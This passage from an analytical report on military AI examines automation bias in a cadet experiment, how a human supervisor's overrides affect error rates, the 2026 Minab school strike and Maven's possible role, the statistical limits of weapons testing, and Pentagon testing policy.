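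Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
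| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They were also better calibrated to evidence about the adviser's quality, changing their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the public hardly distinguished between the two advisers.

It is less clear why the cadets and the public differed. Members of the public scored 52 percent in practice, close to chance, so it made sense for many of them to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also answered three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped, though the study can't show that it did. In the full nine-country survey, overreliance was worst among people who knew a little about AI.

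Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overreliance. That figure is probably far too high. Each round had only two possible answers, so people could reject correct advice only if their own first answer was wrong. About half of the advice was correct, so the cadets' rate of 44 percent of all rounds would mean that they started with the wrong answer and rejected the advice in nearly nine in ten of the rounds where it was correct. Yet they had answered 77 percent of the practice rounds correctly. The count probably includes many people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

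The experiment may also make supervision look easier than it is. The advice participants received was wrong about half the time, much more often than an army would want from any system it used. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system get 200 targets right has less reason to look closely at the next one. The study also measured only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice, and could not measure the other, failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

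### What a supervisor adds

A supervisor can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a machine errs in 10 percent of cases, and the supervisor corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of the machine's good decisions. If $e$ is the machine's error rate, $c$ the share of errors corrected and $w$ the share of good decisions overridden, the error rate after supervision is:

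$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,w = 0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

So 9.5 percent of cases still go wrong. In every 100 cases the supervisor fixes five errors and adds 4.5 new ones. The result changes a great deal with the quality of the machine, even if the supervisor's two rates stay the same:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate with the same supervisor |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
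| 5% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 5.5% |

This supervisor greatly improves a poor machine but makes a good one worse, because a good machine makes many more correct decisions that the supervisor can wrongly override. If a machine errs 1 percent of the time, someone who catches half its errors improves the results only if they override fewer than about one in 200 of its correct decisions.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots let the computer fly the aircraft during a catapult launch from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, pilots should watch closely but try to "remain out of the loop".

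However, counting all errors equally can hide a supervisor's value. Suppose the machine proposes 100 attacks, ten of them on the wrong targets, and the supervisor can only veto. With the same rates, the supervisor prevents 5 of the 10 wrongful attacks but also blocks 4.5 valid ones. If a commander considers a wrongful attack four times as bad as a missed target, and the lesser error counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 40 units to 24.5. In missile defense, a missed target may be the worse error. If it is four times as bad as a wrongful shot, the same supervisor raises total harm from 10 units to 23.

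How well a supervisor catches errors also depends on what the person can see. In April 1999, an American F-15E crew launched a bomb at a suspected radar site in Serbia and steered it using video from a camera in its nose. About 12 seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A later review of the tape showed a church and no identifiable radar. The officer noticed the error because he had a fresh view of the target, which the people who supplied the coordinates did not have, and he could act on it because he could still change the bomb's course.

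Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defenses. Five seconds might prevent the most automatic approvals, but it is less than the roughly nine seconds the F-15E crew took and less than the cadets had to judge the shape of a wing. The rule would also do nothing about an error in a file written years earlier.

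### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from about 150 to 180. A week later, President Trump told reporters that Iran was responsible but gave no evidence, ProPublica reported. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to an American strike and a probable intelligence error, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

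The evidence about the bad data is fairly strong. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on a site that had once been part of their base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. US officials told reporters that an American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database (summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026). The main database still listed the site as a military facility when the war began.

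AI was certainly part of the wider campaign. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through the Maven system to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and that people approved the strike. None of this shows what AI did with this target.

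Accounts differ on what led to the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who in March blamed intelligence work done by people. They said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that Central Command had built up over decades. Human reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images. Nobody has established whether they did. These sources were partly describing usual practice, and they spoke long before investigators had finished.

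Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The two accounts are compatible, because Maven can rank and recommend targets that people put on a list years earlier. In that case, the software would have repeated the old error rather than created it. There is no public evidence that Claude or any other model misidentified the school.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told reporters they blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. Some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets, according to 凤凰网. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If the officials are right, people took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the information had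 been checked, which is the kind of automation bias that the cadet experiment could not test.

Some headlines went further and put AI first, such as Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although that article also lists outdated intelligence and staffing cuts among the causes. An article in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that the Pentagon's way of selecting targets was deeply flawed whether or not it used AI.

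The inquiry's report might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told staff that it would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, Bloomberg reported in October (cited in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). On October 23, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, which is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

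People have made mistakes like the one at Minab without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mislocated a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still gave the embassy's old address. Minab therefore doesn't show that AI-assisted targeting is less reliable than the older method. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, but nobody has published a full count of wrongful strikes, so the error rate is unknown.

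Speed could still make old errors more harmful, as Scharre's argument predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one target record in 200 is out of date, and that commanders need three days after the first wrongful strike to recheck the rest of the list. During those three days, they would hit an average of 1.5 wrong targets at 100 strikes a day and 15 at 1,000 a day, even with equally accurate records. According to 凤凰网, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, so the slower step may be finding out which other records have the same problem.

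Information that could have saved the school was available outside the targeting database. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned it up, so a reviewer with internet access might have found the error in minutes.

Software can also make such searches. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the main database, so people have to. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps.

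Suppose a check for outdated records examines 1,000 targets, five of which have outdated records. If it catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 995, analysts receive about 54 warnings. They can investigate 54 targets much more thoroughly than 1,000. But the check misses the fifth outdated record, and analysts who have learned to rely on warnings are less likely to look at it.

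## Whether testing can show reliability before use

A good test could expose a faulty program months before a strike, while a last check of the target list can catch an error only hours before. All three views of military AI depend on what tests can prove. Those who favor machines assume a good test record will carry over to war. Critics assume the most harmful failures will come from situations no tester thought to include. Those who would divide the work between people and machines need separate results for each task in each condition, which takes far more testing than one overall score.

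### What a run of clean trials proves

If a machine's true failure rate is $p$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence rule out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is given by:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

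The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 percent, but not a stronger one. If a single trial fails, the same claim takes over half as many trials again:

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 percent | 30 | About 47 |
| Under 1 percent | 300 | About 470 |
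| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Testing a $500 drone in 30,000 flights would cost $15 million if each flight used up a drone. A large army could afford that, but at 20 flights a day the tests would take about four years. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so even 300 live shots would cost more than $1 billion. The aviation target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore also analyze each component and add backups. Engineers can do much the same for rule-based weapons, but this is harder for a learned program because nobody wrote its rules.

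The same arithmetic applies to people, and no army has tested its soldiers on 30,000 checkpoint decisions to measure how often they shoot the wrong person. Machines are easier to test in one respect, because engineers can run a thousand copies of a program at once and pool the results, whereas one crew's record is weak evidence about another crew.

Comparing a machine with people takes fewer trials when the difference is large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each side needs about:

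$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If one side misses 15 percent of targets and the other misses 25 percent, about 250 trials on each side are enough to show the difference. In the earlier example based on Arkin's standard, ordinary crews made 8 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 engagements and the machine made 5. Showing that difference would take about 11,000 engagements on each side. Testers can therefore compare rates of missed targets with fairly few trials, but it is much harder to compare rates of wrongful attacks, which are central to the moral argument.

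### What the bound does not cover

The $3/n$ rule assumes that each trial is a fresh, independent draw from the conditions of interest. Trials on the same range on the same day are not independent, because they share the weather, the light and often the target. If testers run 30 trials a day for ten days, and results within a day have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction gives an effective number of:

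$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{300}{1+(30-1)\times 0.5} \approx 19$$

Those 300 clean trials then support a claim of only about "under 15 percent".

The bound also covers only the mix of conditions in the test. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in clear weather and 30 in fog, the overall bound is 1 percent, but the bound for fog alone is 10 percent, and there is no bound for snow. If half of wartime attacks took place in fog, the failure rate could be as high as 5 percent without contradicting the test results.

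An enemy who adapts can make the bound that testing puts on the failure rate meaningless. A weakness that appears at random in one case in 10,000 has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in 300 trials, but an enemy who discovers it may be able to trigger it in every attack. The practice games of KataGo, a Go program, rarely contained the rings of stones that amateurs later used to beat it. Paying people to look for such weaknesses is a more efficient way to find them than running more random trials.

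A software update creates a different problem, because the trials were done on a version that the army no longer uses. Engineers can rerun old tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything that used to work, but those tests may miss new faults. This weakens one of the main advantages claimed for machines, which is quick recovery. An army can send out a new version within hours of discovering an enemy's trick, but that version will have almost no test record.

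AI agents that keep a memory can change without an update. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, for example that a system will behave repeatably and that its inputs can be specified in advance. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support broad claims about how an agent will behave in a headquarters, but that with mature methods they could support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or obeys limits enforced by separate software. They also suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

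### What a fair comparison would look like

No public trial appears to have compared trained operators and military AI across all the conditions in dispute. A fair one would need five features:

| Feature | How to do it |
|---|---|
| Same tasks | Give crews and machines the same targets, decoys, information and time |
| Tired and rested operators | Test the same crews after a full night's sleep, and again late in a long shift after a short one |
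| Familiar and unfamiliar settings | Have outsiders choose the new settings and keep them secret from crews and developers |
| An opposing team | Let it jam and deceive, with equal time and money to spend against each side, and let it try again after seeing the first results |
| Full reporting | Count every launch, both kinds of error, and every decision the machine referred to a person |

The result would depend heavily on what the opposing team knows at the start. In a real war the enemy will probably capture some drones, so in at least some rounds the team should get a copy of the machine to practice on. Repeated rounds are also needed to measure how quickly crews and engineers recover from a new trick.

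Such a study would need 3,000 trials. It would test a machine, a rested crew and a tired crew in familiar and unfamiliar settings, with and without an opposing team, which makes 12 combinations at 250 trials each. That many trials is practical for recognizing vehicles in video or choosing weapons for targets, but not for firing missiles, where most trials would have to be simulated. Adding crews who work with the machine would take another 2,000 trials if they too were tested both tired and rested.

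Full reporting matters because a developer could otherwise publish only its lucky results. A machine that fails 10 percent of the time has a 4 percent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. But a developer who runs 20 batches of 30 trials has a 58 percent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures.

Existing military trials have only some of these features. The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment gave people and software the same problems but had no enemy trying to fool them. Ukraine's September trial of guided drones held seven companies to the same rules but had no human pilots for comparison.

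### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-measured civilian case of a tireless machine doing a dangerous job alongside people. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human crash rates on similar roads. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. However, Waymo was studying its own cars, and the 85 percent figure rests on few crashes because serious ones are rare. The mileage was also too low to compare deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the $3/n$ rule, showing a lower rate would take roughly 250 million miles without a death.

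Still, this is good evidence that a machine can beat ordinary drivers, including tired and drunk ones, in places its developers know well. Cummings (2026) rejects that conclusion in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*. She argues that no company runs a truly self-driving car, because remote operators help when the software can't interpret a scene, and that any claim that AI drives better than people is therefore false. That goes too far, since a car with occasional remote help may still crash less often than a human driver. But her point about remote help matters for weapons. A taxi can stop and wait for an operator, but a missile can't stop in flight, and a drone can't contact its operator if its communications are jammed.

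Cummings also sorted California's self-driving crashes from 2023 by cause:

| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes hard for something that isn't there and another car hits it from behind | 50% |
| Poor response to unexpected behavior by others | 33% |
| Missed object | 10% |
| Bad plan, although the car sensed the scene correctly | 7% |

The first share is much larger than the one in her 2025 paper, and some of those cars may have braked for something real. She compares the first share with that of human drivers, who are hit from behind in only about 30 percent of their crashes. But a larger share need not mean more crashes of this kind. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and machines had 20, machines would be hit from behind 10 times and people 30.

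Individual cases reveal more about unfamiliar conditions. In late 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled over to the curb. It had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, yet it sped up. Cummings thinks a human driver would probably not have driven on after hitting someone. Waymo later had to recall its whole fleet because its cars kept driving around stopped school buses. This was a common-cause failure, which Waymo could correct in every car.

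According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smallest categories in the table. False detections and poor responses to other people became apparent only on real streets. She sees this as further support for her earlier proposal for physical test ranges, and suggests that governments and companies share the cost. She also wants countries to agree on test procedures and be open about results, because self-driving companies have not shared what they learned from crashes. Airlines in the 1990s, by contrast, shared accident reports on new automation. In this paper she prefers strict testing to a general ban on AI in weapons, since the same technology also guides airliners and household devices.

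Driving is a poor comparison for war because few people on the road are trying to make a car fail. Other drivers want to avoid a collision, traffic laws make their behavior fairly predictable, and a taxi covers the same streets every day. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilize a driverless taxi simply by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Waymo's millions of miles include very little opposition of that kind, so they support the case for machines in familiar conditions but provide almost no evidence about adversarial ones.

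### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets, its surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Earlier evidence is therefore not sufficient indefinitely under the directive, but officials decide which changes are substantial.

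It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Tests with an operator approving each attack would also provide little evidence about the same weapon if commanders stopped requiring that approval in a crisis. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy require the approval.

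The presidential order of June 2026 to update the directive also requires an annual review, according to CSIS. One of its aims is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that rushed changes could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an attack, so that the host country would expel American forces.

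### How well the department checks its systems

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines how the Pentagon applies its principles for safe and trustworthy AI. GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six had identified operational risks. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles, but nine had set up an oversight body or started to.

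The answers date from the summer of 2025, and GAO warns that they can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. The survey covered procedures and did not measure how often any system fails.

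Some of the obstacles to testing were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the department's assessment tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' models. Testers who can't see a model's training data have trouble telling which conditions are unfamiliar to it. The office in charge of this work had filled three of its ten positions by February.

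Larger cuts hit the Pentagon's independent testing office, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of new weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that its civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The office also removed 90 of the 173 weapon programs on its oversight list, some because they had ended or merged and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian employee rose from about 1.6 to 2.8.

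GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that, after cuts to their office, staff who assess weapons programs said they had to cover subjects they did not know well. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, among other subjects. These employees had an interest in defending their office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cuts. But having fewer jamming specialists will probably make it harder to test AI weapons in the conditions where people most doubt their reliability.

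### The case for speed

Hegseth argued that the testing office had redundant functions that hurt the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force who likewise refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The best argument behind such statements is that delay also causes deaths, since soldiers who go without a working drone defense for six months while testers examine it may die from attacks it would have stopped.

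The two risks can be compared directly. Let $q$ be the chance that a new system has a serious hidden fault, $c$ the chance that testing would find it, and $D$ the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause. If each month of delay costs $L$ lives, then a test lasting $t$ months saves lives overall when:

$$q\,c\,D > L\,t$$

If a system has a 20 percent chance of containing a fault that would kill 100 people, and a test would find that fault 80 percent of the time, testing saves 16 lives on average. If each month of delay leads to five deaths, the test is worth running if it takes no more than about three months. An army under daily attack loses more lives to delay than an army at peace, so it should accept shorter tests.

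But $L$ is positive only if the new system is better than what soldiers already have, and finding that out often requires a test. The argument is strongest for a defense against an attack that is already killing people, because crews can quickly see whether the defense works. It is weaker for target selection, where a wrongful attack may go unnoticed for days.

Cutting tests may also speed up adoption less than Hegseth expects. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of autonomous drones, identifies eight kinds of barrier to adopting military AI. They include military culture, slow budgeting and politics, and a lack of alternatives to Chinese drone parts, none of which shorter tests would fix. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, thinks a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers, but perhaps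 too late to build the drones and learn to use them. He recommends modernizing tests rather than drastically cutting them, partly because soldiers won't use machines they don't trust.

Better testing methods could save time without weakening the evidence of reliability. A GAO review described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Early tests can find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

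An army can also gather evidence while using a system, starting with tasks where a failure does little harm and expanding as it records more uses without a failure. Ten thousand missions without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is under 3 in 10,000 for missions of that kind, as long as the software and the enemy's methods stayed the same. Someone would have to keep monitoring for failures after deployment, but in GAO's survey three of the ten respondents did not know whether their system's output would be continuously monitored.
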